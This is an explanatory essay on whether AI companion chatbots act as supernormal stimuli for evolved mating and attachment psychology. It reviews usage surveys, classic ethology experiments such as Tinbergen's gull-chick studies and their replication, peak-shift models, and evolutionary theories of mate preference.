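# AI companions as supernormal stimuli for evolved mating and attachment psychology

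## What AI companions are and what the supernormal-stimulus claim says

An AI companion is a conversational AI system built or used for a continuing emotional or romantic relationship. The user writes or speaks to the same character over weeks or years, usually on a phone. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that these products, together with services such as Snapchat's My AI, have hundreds of millions of users. Many other people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for the same purpose.

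Some biologists and psychologists explain the appeal of AI companions with an idea from the study of animal behaviour, the supernormal stimulus. This is an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural cue for which the response evolved. On this view, a chatbot that answers at once, never loses patience and looks however the user likes can set off human courtship and bonding more strongly than a person can. A sceptic can accept that chatbots appeal to people but doubt that they draw a stronger response than a person would, since users may turn to them when nobody else is available. In a poll that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center published as *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 59% of the Americans who use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes agreed that it gives them the support they need.

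### Three kinds of companion

Dedicated companion apps are designed for the relationship itself. On Replika, which the company Luka released in 2017, each user creates a character and chooses its name and appearance. *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026) describes how Marigold, a relationship researcher, bought a Replika Pro subscription, picked the avatar of an attractive middle-aged man, named him Nate and chatted with him for a few weeks, with her husband's approval. On Character.AI and Chai, users publish characters they have written and talk to those written by others. XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, is older than the large language models that now run most such products.

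Romance products offer only a girlfriend, a boyfriend or a sexual partner. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that role-play romantic and sexual scenes and generate pictures or videos of the character on request. Many also have a voice feature that lets the user "call" the character.

Companies sell general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for work, study and search, but these probably account for most companionship with AI. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a trial, and 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year. They also report that 5% used AI made for companionship and 68% used general-purpose AI. Both percentages presumably describe that third, since 68% is too large to be a share of the whole sample. If so, fewer than 2% of those surveyed had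 used a dedicated companion app in the past year. ChatGPT was the most common platform even for romance among the young adults whom Willoughby and colleagues surveyed.

All of these offer the user a fairly similar experience. A language model alone doesn't remember past conversations. Companies add memory by saving past chats, or notes on them, and inserting the relevant parts into the text that the model processes before each reply, so the character can ask how yesterday's interview went. To create a persona, they add a written description of the character's name, temperament and history to the same text, and some companies also train the model on conversation in a suitable style. They also add a voice and an avatar. The character is available to its one user at any hour, with no job, family or bad mood to compete for its attention.

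### How many people use them

Published estimates of how many people use AI companions range from a few per cent to nearly three quarters, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. The most quoted survey is *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), produced for Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children's use of media. The group followed it with *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, also surveyed schoolchildren, and OPB reported the results in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Gallup has run two relevant polls. Gault (2026) reported the larger one in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, and Willoughby and colleagues quote the other.

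| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | The same teenagers | Use for social interaction or relationships of any kind | 33% |
| Robb and Mann | The same teenagers | Use for romantic or flirtatious interaction | 8% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
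| Gault, on Gallup | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use the internet, May 2026 | Social, emotional and personal purposes | 27% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Discuss feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
| OPB, on the JED Foundation | 5,500 US schoolchildren aged 9–17 | Both schoolwork and company, or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two thirds |
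| Willoughby and colleagues, on Gallup | 2,500 US adults aged 18–28 | Used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the last month | 10% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | 2,431 US adults aged 18–30 with a human partner | "Often" chat with a romantic AI companion | 15% |

The 72% figure needs the most careful reading because it is the most widely repeated. Robb and Mann described AI companions to respondents as something like "digital friends or characters" that they could text or talk with at any time. They gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but said that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. Trying a companion once was enough to be included in the 72%. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with the language models behind them, though he thought the true number was still large. The survey's other results suggest that fewer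 teenagers had anything like a relationship with an AI companion. 46% of the teenagers saw AI companions as a tool or program, 12% used them for emotional or mental health support, and 9% saw them as a friend or best friend.

Wording also explains the gap between the two 2026 surveys of American children. The JED Foundation's wording, using AI "when stressed", is broad. It would seem to cover a 15-year-old in OPB's story who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be all right after a chemistry test. Common Sense Media asked only children who use AI, and its question was about discussing feelings or personal problems. Its 37% is about 32% of all children. Only 5% of all the children said they would turn to a chatbot first with such a problem.

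Roughly 30% of people in these otherwise dissimilar samples had used AI for company or comfort at some point. In the UK sample, only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The reporting also uses the word "companion" inconsistently. Gault writes both that 33% of Gallup's respondents had used AI as a companion and that 33% "had an AI companion", but only the second wording suggests a lasting bond.

Romantic use is lower, at 8% to 15%. Surprisingly, the figure is higher for people with partners than for young adults in general, and among those with partners, married people reported more use than those who were dating (17% against 13%). The wording of the question may explain part of this. Willoughby and colleagues defined romantic AI companions as systems that simulate "romantic, sexual, or emotional relationships", which covers more than girlfriends and boyfriends, and they let respondents decide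 what "often" meant. They also recruited by quota from a commercial survey panel, which is weaker than random sampling, and they say that an exact rate is hard to determine. The 10% is probably the safer estimate for young Americans.

### The ideas behind the claim

The biologist Niko Tinbergen coined the term "supernormal stimulus" after experiments including some in which birds preferred to sit on giant, bright blue dummy eggs rather than their own. A dummy egg is supernormal only if the bird responds to it more strongly than to the real egg, rather than merely accepting it as a decoy.

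Evolutionary mismatch is a broader concept than supernormal stimuli. It occurs when a trait that helped survival or reproduction in past environments works differently in a new one. For example, a taste for sugar helped people find ripe fruit when fruit was scarce, but has different effects where sweets are always available. Supernormal stimuli are one cause of mismatch, but it can also arise without an exaggerated stimulus, as when humans learn to fear snakes more readily than cars. The distinction matters for AI companions because loneliness in a modern city could be a mismatch, and chatbots could relieve or worsen it without being supernormal stimuli.

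Applying the supernormal-stimulus claim to chatbots relies on two parts of human psychology, mate preferences and the attachment system. A mate preference is a tendency to favour certain traits in a sexual or romantic partner. Evolutionary psychologists expect women to be more selective than men on average, because pregnancy and childbirth mean that a poor choice has worse consequences for women. Swissinfo's *Digital love* gives this account and adds that culture also shapes these tendencies. The attachment system motivates people to seek closeness to a protective figure when distressed. It is easiest to see in a small child who runs to a parent, but adults turn to partners and close friends in a similar way and grieve when they lose them. Psychologists pair it with a caregiving system, which motivates people to comfort and protect someone who seems distressed. A chatbot that says it is lonely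 might trigger the caregiving system.

### From Barrett's book to the papers of 2026

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, brought Tinbergen's term to a general readership in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. Summarising the book for the magazine *The Scientist*, she argued that human instincts for food, sex and territory developed for life on the savannah and have not kept pace with modern surroundings. She pointed out that humans make their own supernormal stimuli, whereas animals mostly encounter ones made by experimenters. Her examples include sugary drinks, pornography, television and stuffed animals with huge eyes. She also thought that people, unlike Tinbergen's birds, could notice the trick and override the instinct.

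Barrett applies the concept to French fries, obesity and the wars of the twentieth century. A concept that broad needs a narrower definition before anyone can test it on chatbots. Daniel Akst, who reviewed the book for the Wall Street Journal, also objected that Barrett had not weighed the costs of such stimuli against their often substantial benefits. Much the same objection applies to the claim about AI companions.

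Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales, applied evolutionary thinking to artificial partners and friends in *Artificial Intimacy: Virtual Friends, Digital Lovers, and Algorithmic Matchmakers* (2021), published a year before ChatGPT came out. The book's central point is that AI systems can already learn and exploit human social needs, and are getting better at it. This adds to Barrett's picture because a plaster egg stays as its maker painted it, while developers can adjust a chatbot to whatever keeps people talking, and each user can then adjust it further.

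By 2026 the idea was common enough to appear in a blog post, *Falling In Love With AI* (2026), which describes brains as running on algorithms that evolved for survival and reproduction, and AI as a powerful tool to hack them. Researchers approached the subject in different ways. Désirée Popelka, Renzo Bianchi and Bruno Lemaitre took an evolutionary approach in their review, "Outsourcing Love: an Evolutionary Approach to the Virtual Girlfriend Experience", which PsyPost covered in *study explores how virtual girlfriend experiences tap evolved relationship motivations*. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School started from attachment instead.

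### A claim about mating and a claim about attachment

The division is a sensible one, because "AI companions are supernormal stimuli" runs together two claims that could come apart.

According to the mating claim, the companion exaggerates the natural cues of a desirable partner, which are looks, kindness, wit and sexual interest. The user feels attracted to it and spends time and money on it that might have gone into courting a person. According to the attachment claim, the natural cue is a protective figure who is nearby and responds when one is upset. The companion exaggerates this availability and responsiveness, and the user turns to it in distress, relies on it and misses it when it is gone.

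An AI companion can engage attachment psychology without mating psychology, or the reverse. A teenager who tells a chatbot about a quarrel at home may feel no romantic interest in it. But 11% of the partnered young adults in *Secret Soulmates* used several romantic companions or platforms, which looks more like seeking sexual variety than attachment to one protective figure. A user who falls in love with a single Replika character and talks to it every night would be an example of both.

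Popularity alone supports neither claim. Among the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey who had used AI companions, 30% gave entertainment as a reason and 28% gave curiosity about the technology, while 17% valued constant availability. Eighty per cent of these users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less. These figures are poor evidence that AI companions provide a stronger cue than real people do for the typical young user. The effect could still be strong in a minority, which a survey of mostly casual users would not identify well.

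The two claims also rest on different kinds of evidence. The mating claim relies on evolutionary theory and on surveys of what users say they want, while attachment has been studied in an experiment. In the trial that followed their intake survey, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that sought a relationship more or less strongly and measured, among other things, how sad participants felt when conversations ended. But the trial compared chatbots with other chatbots, and testing whether they are supernormal requires comparing them with people.

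## How an exaggerated cue can beat the real one

In the 1930s and 1940s, ethologists, who study the natural behaviour of animals, developed a way to compare artificial cues with real ones. They showed an animal several dummies, or a dummy and the real thing, and counted its responses. Their results show how an animal can respond more strongly to an imitation than to the real thing, and they set a standard for anyone making the same claim about AI companions.

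### Gull chicks and the red rod

A herring gull chick pecks at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen thought that innate behaviour like this depends on only a few features of what the animal sees. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he called these features "sign stimuli" and proposed that each innate response has its own "innate releasing mechanism" in the nervous system. Male sticklebacks, for example, attacked crude models with a red belly and showed little interest in lifelike models without one. If so few features control a response, an experimenter can exaggerate them and leave out the rest of the animal.

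The ornithologist Friedrich Goethe tested the gull's red patch on four chicks in the 1930s. He used two stuffed gull heads and painted the patch on one of them yellow to match the bill. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks from an incubator, which had never seen a parent, showed the same preference.

In a larger study published in 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly different model heads and compared how often the chicks pecked at each. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) reports that models with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than normal ones, but the strongest response was to an object that hardly resembled a gull, a slender red rod with three white rings just behind its pointed end.

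On Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, Ross-Smith found that chicks of a related gull species also pecked faster at a rod with white rings than at a parent's bill. To find out why, Ross-Smith varied the rod's thickness and the number and width of its rings, then added its features to a plain model one at a time or took them away. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that a chick crouching in the nest sees the parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks longer and thinner. Ross-Smith found little support for this explanation. It doesn't account for the white rings, and chicks of several gull species whose parents have no red patch also respond more strongly to exaggerated models.

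The chicks chose food that was thin, red or striped, so the rod may exaggerate the features of food rather than of a bill. Ross-Smith could not rule out a third possibility, that the response is a by-product of how a chick's nervous system works. Biologists agree that chicks respond more strongly to the rod than to the bill, but even in this best-known example of a supernormal stimulus, they don't agree on which natural cue the rod exaggerates.

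Ross-Smith also found that chicks pecked about twice as fast at the plain model in tests where most of the other models had several of the rod's features. Ross-Smith suggests that the attractive models raised the chicks' pecking in general. This complicates the idea that a supernormal object spoils an animal's interest in the ordinary one. The finding is only a hint because it comes from comparing two separate experiments, and it covers minutes of a chick's life rather than months.

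### How Tinbergen's account changed

Textbooks often pair the rod with Tinbergen's 1947 experiment on the colour of the patch. He showed chicks cardboard heads with yellow bills and patches that varied in colour and position. In the data he first published, in Dutch in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although the usual summary is that they preferred red.

Tinbergen later blamed a flaw in his method. He had shown the red model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures to correct for this. According to Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved to Oxford, and ten Cate compared them with the published accounts. In an essay whose abstract Machteld reprints, ten Cate reports that Tinbergen's accounts of when and how he did the experiment, and of what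 he found, drifted further and further from the data. Tinbergen eventually described showing every model equally often, an experiment he never carried out. A news report in *Nature*, quoted in the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009), compared the study to an anecdote that became "slightly more legendary" with each retelling.

Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, made replicas of the original models and ran two experiments. One followed Tinbergen's actual procedure, showing the red patch more often than the others, and red was again not the favourite. The other used the procedure Tinbergen had only described, showing every model equally often. This time red came first, and the other models kept the same order. As Tinbergen had suspected, the chicks' interest in the red model had fallen disproportionately when they saw it too often.

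Tinbergen was roughly right about the chicks, although his data had not shown it. The replication tested the colour of a natural cue, and the evidence for the rod comes from other experiments. The replication is also a warning for research on chatbots, because showing the best cue more often was enough to make it lose first place. A chatbot that beats a human partner in one short session might not beat one after a month of daily use, and a fair comparison would need to give people equal exposure to both.

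### Eggs, bottles and begging calls

Dummy eggs allow a cleaner test than model heads because a bird can choose between two of them at its own nest. Some of the birds that preferred Tinbergen's giant blue dummies to their own eggs kept sliding off them. Ross-Smith lists similar preferences for particular sizes or colours of egg in herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* describes a 1937 experiment by Koehler and Zagarus on ringed plovers, whose eggs have dark brown speckles on light brown. The plovers preferred dummies with black speckles on white, which stood out more.

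Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent made these tests much more precise. As Ruwet (1999) recounts in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, their group at Groningen studied herring gulls over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, offering the birds pairs of dummies to find out which features they used to recognise an egg. When two grey dummies lay on the nest rim, the gulls consistently chose the lighter one, but they did not reliably prefer white to darker shades.

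A more famous case, involving beetles, is weaker evidence that an exaggerated cue can beat the real one. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of the Australian beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown with small raised beads of glass. This is good evidence that a male will accept a bottle, but it doesn't show that he would choose it over a female sitting next to it. Many stories about people who fall in love with chatbots likewise describe a strong response without a comparison.

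Observers can also wrongly assume that a cue is supernormal. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and a common explanation for why the hosts feed the cuckoo chick is that its begging calls stimulate them more than those of their own young. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes an experiment that played such calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The researchers expected the parents to bring more food. Neither parent did, and the males brought less. An exaggerated signal can evidently put some animals off, and researchers can only find this out by measuring the response.

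### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated cues. In peak shift, an animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from a similar unrewarded one responds most to a third stimulus, which differs from the unrewarded one even more than the rewarded one does. In the classic demonstration, a 1959 study summarised by Ghirlanda and Enquist, Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres but not to light of a second wavelength. When he tested them on a range of colours, they responded most to one they had never been rewarded for, on the side of 550 away from the second wavelength. The shift was larger when the two training colours were closer together, and it disappeared when they were far apart.

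The traditional explanation comes from the psychologists Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull. Rewarding an animal at one value of a cue creates a tendency to respond that spreads to similar values and weakens with distance, called an excitatory gradient. Non-reward creates a tendency not to respond, which spreads in the same way and is called an inhibitory gradient. The animal's response at any value is the excitatory gradient minus the inhibitory one. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, a review of tests of animals' emotional states, shows both gradients as bell curves.

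Here is an example with made-up numbers. Let x be the size of some feature, and suppose the animal gets a reward at 10 and nothing at 8. The two gradients are

E(x) = exp(−(x − 10)² / 8)

I(x) = 0.6 · exp(−(x − 8)² / 8)

and the net response is E(x) − I(x).

| Cue x | Excitation E | Inhibition I | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 10 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
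| 10.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response is strongest near 10.7, although the animal has never received a reward there. The excitatory curve is flat at its top, so a small step from 10 towards 11 loses very little excitation. The inhibitory curve is still falling steeply there, so the net response rises. Further out, little inhibition remains and excitation drops quickly. By about 11.4 the net response is back to 0.64, and beyond that the animal prefers the original. The example also reproduces the effect of distance that Hanson found. If the unrewarded value is 4 instead of 8, the peak is at about 10.04, a shift too small for an experimenter to notice.

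The exaggerated cue in this example is at most about 10% more effective than the rewarded one. Real shifts can be small too. In a bumblebee experiment in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, the bees visited the rewarded stimulus and its shifted neighbour about equally. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, call the preference "directional, but limited" and explain it by the risk of mistakes. Their bumblebees had to tell rewarding flowers from similar unrewarding ones. A bee that visits flowers of an unusual colour, further from that of the unrewarding ones, is less likely to pick an unrewarding one by accident, so peak shift can be a sensible way to act when the cues are uncertain.

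An exaggerated cue can also affect the choice of a mate. Young zebra finches learn what each sex looks like from their parents. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite a study in which males preferred females whose beak colour was further from their father's than their mother's was, which suggests that an animal can learn to prefer a partner more feminine than any it has met.

### Errors that cost something on one side only

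In *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, the psychologist John Staddon (1975) proposed an explanation that doesn't need training. He argued that selection can be lopsided. Suppose that undersized eggs are fairly common in a species and seldom hatch. Birds that neglect them in favour of larger eggs will leave more young. But no egg in the wild is twice the normal size, so a bird that would prefer one never loses young as a result. Over many generations, selection weakens any preference for undersized eggs but not for oversized ones. The preference can then keep rising past the largest natural egg, though this shows only when an experimenter offers the bird a bigger one made of plaster.

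Researchers made a similar argument in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of small fish that live in empty snail shells. They printed replica shells with features up to three standard deviations above the average, and the most common pattern was a preference that was still rising at the top of the range. The fish are a good case because the snails are dead, so their shells can't evolve to suit the fish the way a peacock's tail can evolve to suit peahens. However, even the most extreme replicas had features that could occur in nature, and the researchers recommended using more exaggerated shells to test for supernormal stimuli properly.

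Staddon's argument explains why selection would not eliminate a preference for the extreme, but not how that preference arises. Ross-Smith reviews two possible origins. The preference may be an accident, because a nervous system that evolved to handle a limited set of stimuli will respond somehow to others, and occasionally very strongly. Or it may be borrowed from a preference that serves another purpose. For example, females of several fish species prefer red males, including in species whose males are not red, and red is also the colour of nutritious food.

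### What an extreme cue would reveal

Peak shift and Staddon's explanation both predict a stronger response to a slightly exaggerated cue than to the natural one, but they differ when the cue is extreme. In the worked example of peak shift, the response at 14 is only 0.13, about a fifth of the response to the rewarded cue. A preference of Staddon's kind might instead follow a curve that doesn't turn down. One illustrative formula, 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 9))), gives 0.73 at 10, 0.85 at 10.7 and 0.99 at 14. An experiment to distinguish the two explanations needs at least three levels of the cue: natural, slightly exaggerated and extreme.

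Ghirlanda and Enquist found that the pattern of an animal's responses depends on the type of cue. Responses to wavelength or pitch usually peak and then fall, while responses to brightness or loudness tend to keep rising, including after ordinary training. In one experiment, researchers trained two groups of rats to distinguish a 78-decibel noise from an 87-decibel one, rewarding a different noise in each group. Responses kept growing in the direction of the rewarded noise, so rats rewarded for the quieter noise responded more to even quieter noises. Subtracting one bell curve from another can't produce this continued rise.

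Ghirlanda and Enquist explain the stronger response to an exaggerated cue by describing each stimulus as a list of numbers, one for how strongly it activates each receptor cell. To find how far two stimuli overlap, they multiply the numbers cell by cell and add up the products. The animal's response depends on a stimulus's overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one. Take an animal with two receptors, a rewarded light (0.6, 0.2) and a dimmer unrewarded light (0.3, 0.2). The rewarded light scores 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18. A brighter light (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.58 − 0.31 = 0.27, so it draws a stronger response than the rewarded light. When the colour changes instead, some cells become more active and others less. The total activation stays about the same, and the response peaks and then falls.

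An open-ended preference is therefore poor evidence that a response is innate, because training can also produce such a preference. Testing an extreme cue still shows whether the response keeps growing with exaggeration, which a company designing a chatbot would want to know. The theory doesn't predict which pattern chatbots will produce. Warmth and attentiveness don't act on one set of receptors as light does, so researchers have to measure how the response changes with the strength of the cue, as Kirk and colleagues did when they varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship.

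### From gulls to people

Writers on human behaviour apply the concept freely. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation*, for example, applies it to chocolate, pornography and art. It cites the philosophers Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing when defining the concept, although they criticise how the social sciences use it.

De Block and Du Laing object that most evolutionary psychologists took the concept of supernormal stimuli from Lorenz and Tinbergen in an early, undeveloped form. It came with ideas such as the innate releasing mechanism and the fixed action pattern, a stereotyped sequence of movements that a sign stimulus sets off. Ethologists have since dropped most of these ideas. They want anyone who applies the concept to people to use newer theories of how animals select stimuli. This objection weakens the explanation more than the observation, since gull chicks still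 peck at the rod whether or not releasing mechanisms exist. But someone who says a chatbot "triggers an instinct" is relying on a theory that ethologists have mostly abandoned.

They also argue that exploiting a bias works differently in a species with culture, and that this limits how far the concept applies to humans. Unlike gull chicks, people can learn how a chatbot keeps their attention, warn each other and make rules about it. This is close to Barrett's point that humans can notice the trick. Culture can presumably also make the exploitation more effective, when companies study what keeps users talking and copy each other.

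Sweet and fatty food is the standard human example of a supernormal stimulus, but De Block and Du Laing doubt that it is one. People may overeat because of how the body controls appetite rather than because they prefer food sweeter than anything in nature. The same doubt applies to heavy use of AI companions. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours may find it more rewarding than a friend, or may keep going because it is always available. We can't tell which from hours of use alone.

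*Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts* (Burkhardt, 2008) reports Tinbergen's view that ethology could offer the study of humans its method, more than its facts about other species. It also describes an experiment that became famous before anyone had checked it. In 1937 Lorenz and Tinbergen pulled cardboard birds along a rope above young geese, ducks and turkeys. The turkeys gave more alarm calls when the shape had a short neck, like a hawk, than when it had a long one, like a goose. The ducks and geese did not make this distinction. When Lorenz's student Wolfgang Schleidt repeated the work with turkeys in 1961, he found that they responded to speed, not shape. The drawings appeared on textbook covers anyway, and people still put hawk stickers on windows to keep songbirds away, though there is no evidence that the stickers work.

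Three American psychologists had already tried the hawk experiment on white leghorn chickens, failed to reproduce the result and declared the hypothesis untenable. Tinbergen replied that testing one species can't disprove a fact about another. He was right, but by the same reasoning, experiments on gulls can't establish a fact about people. The animal work shows that an animal can prefer an imitation to the real thing, but it would take experiments on people to show whether human courtship or attachment has this weakness, and for which cues.

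Such experiments would also have to account for learning. Tinbergen described cichlid fish that became more selective with experience. A male raised alone would court even a silvery ball, while males raised normally never courted any model, however accurate. Ross-Smith saw a weaker effect in gull chicks, which lost interest in flat models as they grew and pecked more at realistic ones. If people are similar, crude imitations might appeal less to those with more experience of real relationships. In the zebra finches, however, experience created the preference for exaggeration.

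Human preferences for a partner or a confidant are probably partly inherited and partly learned, and learning alone could produce the same behaviour. If someone has had good experiences with attentive friends and bad ones with distracted friends, peak shift would lead them to prefer somebody slightly more attentive than any real friend, and a chatbot could fill that role. This preference might matter just as much to the person as an evolved one, but it would not support a claim about evolved psychology. If peak shift is the cause, attentiveness far beyond the familiar range should lose its appeal.

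### Four conditions for calling a cue supernormal

The experiments and objections suggest four conditions. The list is a synthesis made here and not a standard definition.

1. There is an identified natural cue to which the response evolved.
2. The artificial version is stronger than the natural cue in some feature that one can measure.
3. The animal or person responds more strongly to the artificial version than to the natural cue.
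4. By responding to it, the animal or person loses the benefit that the response evolved to secure.

To show that a stimulus is supernormal, researchers need to name in advance the natural cue it exaggerates. Otherwise they can call anything popular supernormal and then look for an instinct to match. The artificial cue has to be measurably stronger than the natural one, because a plain imitation is only a decoy. Both cues also have to be available and about equally familiar when responses are compared, or the artificial one may draw a stronger response just because the natural one is missing or less familiar.

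| Case | Natural cue | Stronger artificial version | Stronger response? | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull chicks | Parent's bill, or possibly food | Thin red rod with white rings | Yes, more pecks | A meal |
| Ringed plovers | Brown egg with darker speckles | White dummy with black speckles | Yes, when given both | Hatching their own egg |
| Beetles | Probably the colour and texture of a female | Brown bottle with raised beads | Unknown without a choice test | Mating with a female |
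| Barn swallows | Begging calls of their own young | Begging calls of cuckoo chicks | No, and males brought less food | None from extra feeding |

The usual definition of a supernormal stimulus requires only a stronger response. The list also includes the loss of a benefit because a stronger response is sometimes correct. A gull that prefers the larger of two real eggs may be choosing the one more likely to hatch. Barrett gives a clear example of a lost benefit in The Scientist. Female chickadees favour males with high crests, who tend to be the largest and healthiest. When researchers put small pointed caps on undersized males, females chose them over fitter males without caps, and so lost the benefit of a healthier father for their chicks.

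A trait can stop producing the effect for which selection favoured it without leaving the animal any worse off, a point Cofnas (2016) makes about mismatch in general in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*. Mice living where there are no cats, for example, get no benefit from their ways of escaping cats, yet they are better off.

An AI companion could be similar. A man who courts a chatbot instead of a woman may be content, but his courtship will not produce children, the benefit mating psychology evolved to secure. Attachment is harder to judge because it is less clear what its benefit is. If the benefit is protection by someone physically present, no chatbot can supply it. If it is becoming calm enough to cope, a chatbot might supply some of it, and then a strong response to the chatbot would not meet the last condition.

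## Which mate preferences a romance chatbot can satisfy

Evolutionary theories of what people want in a partner suggest which natural cues a romance chatbot might exaggerate. A chatbot does well on some of the traits these theories list but can't supply others at all, so its appeal depends largely on which traits matter when people feel attracted to someone.

### What evolutionary theories say people want

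In 1972, the biologist Robert Trivers set out parental investment theory, which compares the minimum each sex must put into having a child. A man's minimum is one act of sex, while a woman's is nine months of pregnancy and, for most of human history, a long period of breastfeeding. Evolutionary psychologists therefore expect women to be choosier about partners and men to compete harder for them. The difference shrinks in long-term relationships, because a man who helps to raise his children also has a lot to lose.

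In 1993, the psychologists David Buss and David Schmitt proposed sexual strategies theory, which holds that people evolved to pursue both brief and committed relationships and have different preferences for each. They predicted that in brief relationships, men would want a variety of partners more than women do. In committed ones, they expected men to give more weight to youth and looks, which are signs of fertility, and women to give more weight to a man's resources and his willingness to share them.

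People report roughly these preferences. *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries* (Conroy-Beam, Buss and colleagues, 2019) reports that, across the countries studied, both sexes rank kindness, intelligence and health highly but differ in how much they value looks and money.

Psychologists disagree about why men and women differ in their mate preferences. In 1999 Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood reanalysed Buss's survey of 37 cultures and found that the sex difference in preference for a high earner was smaller where women had more equal status. They concluded that women value a man's earnings partly because women have fewer chances to earn. But an evolved preference could also adjust to circumstances, so this finding doesn't settle the question. Narrow samples also make it harder to answer. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* (Goetz, Pillsworth and colleagues,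 2019) cites a check of two leading evolutionary journals in which 81% of the samples came from Western cultures and most consisted of students or people recruited online.

Researchers also dispute the size of the sex difference in mate preferences, partly because it depends on how they combine the preferences. In *How Sexually Dimorphic Are Human Mate Preferences?*, Conroy-Beam, Buss and colleagues (2015) argue that researchers should compare all preferences at once, because people choose whole partners, not single traits. If men and women differ by a modest 0.5 standard deviations on each of five uncorrelated preferences, the combined distance between the sexes is √(5 × 0.5²), or about 1.1 standard deviations, and adding more preferences can only increase it.

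### The argument of "Outsourcing Love"

Popelka, Bianchi and Lemaitre apply these theories to the "girlfriend experience", a term from escort work for paid company that imitates a relationship. According to PsyPost's summary of their review, the experience has gone through three stages. In the first, an escort provides it in person, which takes money and effort, and she can choose her clients. In the second, performers on the subscription site OnlyFans sell pictures and personal messages to many more customers, without physical contact. In the third, an AI companion provides it continuously and adapts to the user. Popelka told Swissinfo that customers pay mainly for emotional give and take, and only secondarily for sex.

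Romance chatbots can satisfy the desire for sexual novelty, because a user can move between partners and scenarios without social consequences. Goetz and colleagues estimate that people in ancestral groups met perhaps a few dozen potential mates in a lifetime, and a user of a companion app can create that many partners in an afternoon. However, novelty doesn't explain why some users stay with a single character for years.

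Youth and good looks come next, and generated pictures can exaggerate both beyond anything in nature. The paper also lists companionship, meaning conversation, support and a sense of being heard. Companionship could fall under the attachment claim as much as the mating claim.

Their fourth motive is control. The user can steer the conversation and decide how the partner responds. Control is harder to fit into the theory of supernormal stimuli because it is closer to the removal of a drawback than to an exaggerated form of a trait that some natural partners have.

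In ordinary courtship both people choose, so someone may want a partner who doesn't want them. An AI companion doesn't choose its user and never refuses. In the computer simulation of a mating market in *How Are Mate Preferences Linked with Actual Mate Selection?* (Conroy-Beam and Buss, 2016), mutual attraction determined the order of pairing. The simulation multiplied each individual's attraction to another by the other's attraction in return, and paired off the couple with the highest product first.

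Suppose a man ends up with the partner for whom the product of his attraction and theirs is highest, with each scored from 0 to 1. In this made-up example, his attraction to one woman is 0.9, but hers to him is 0.2, so the product is 0.18. He and a second woman are attracted to each other at 0.6, which gives 0.36. A chatbot attracts him at only 0.5, but its makers have set it to adore every user, which counts as 1, so the product is 0.5. He ends up with the chatbot although both women attract him more.

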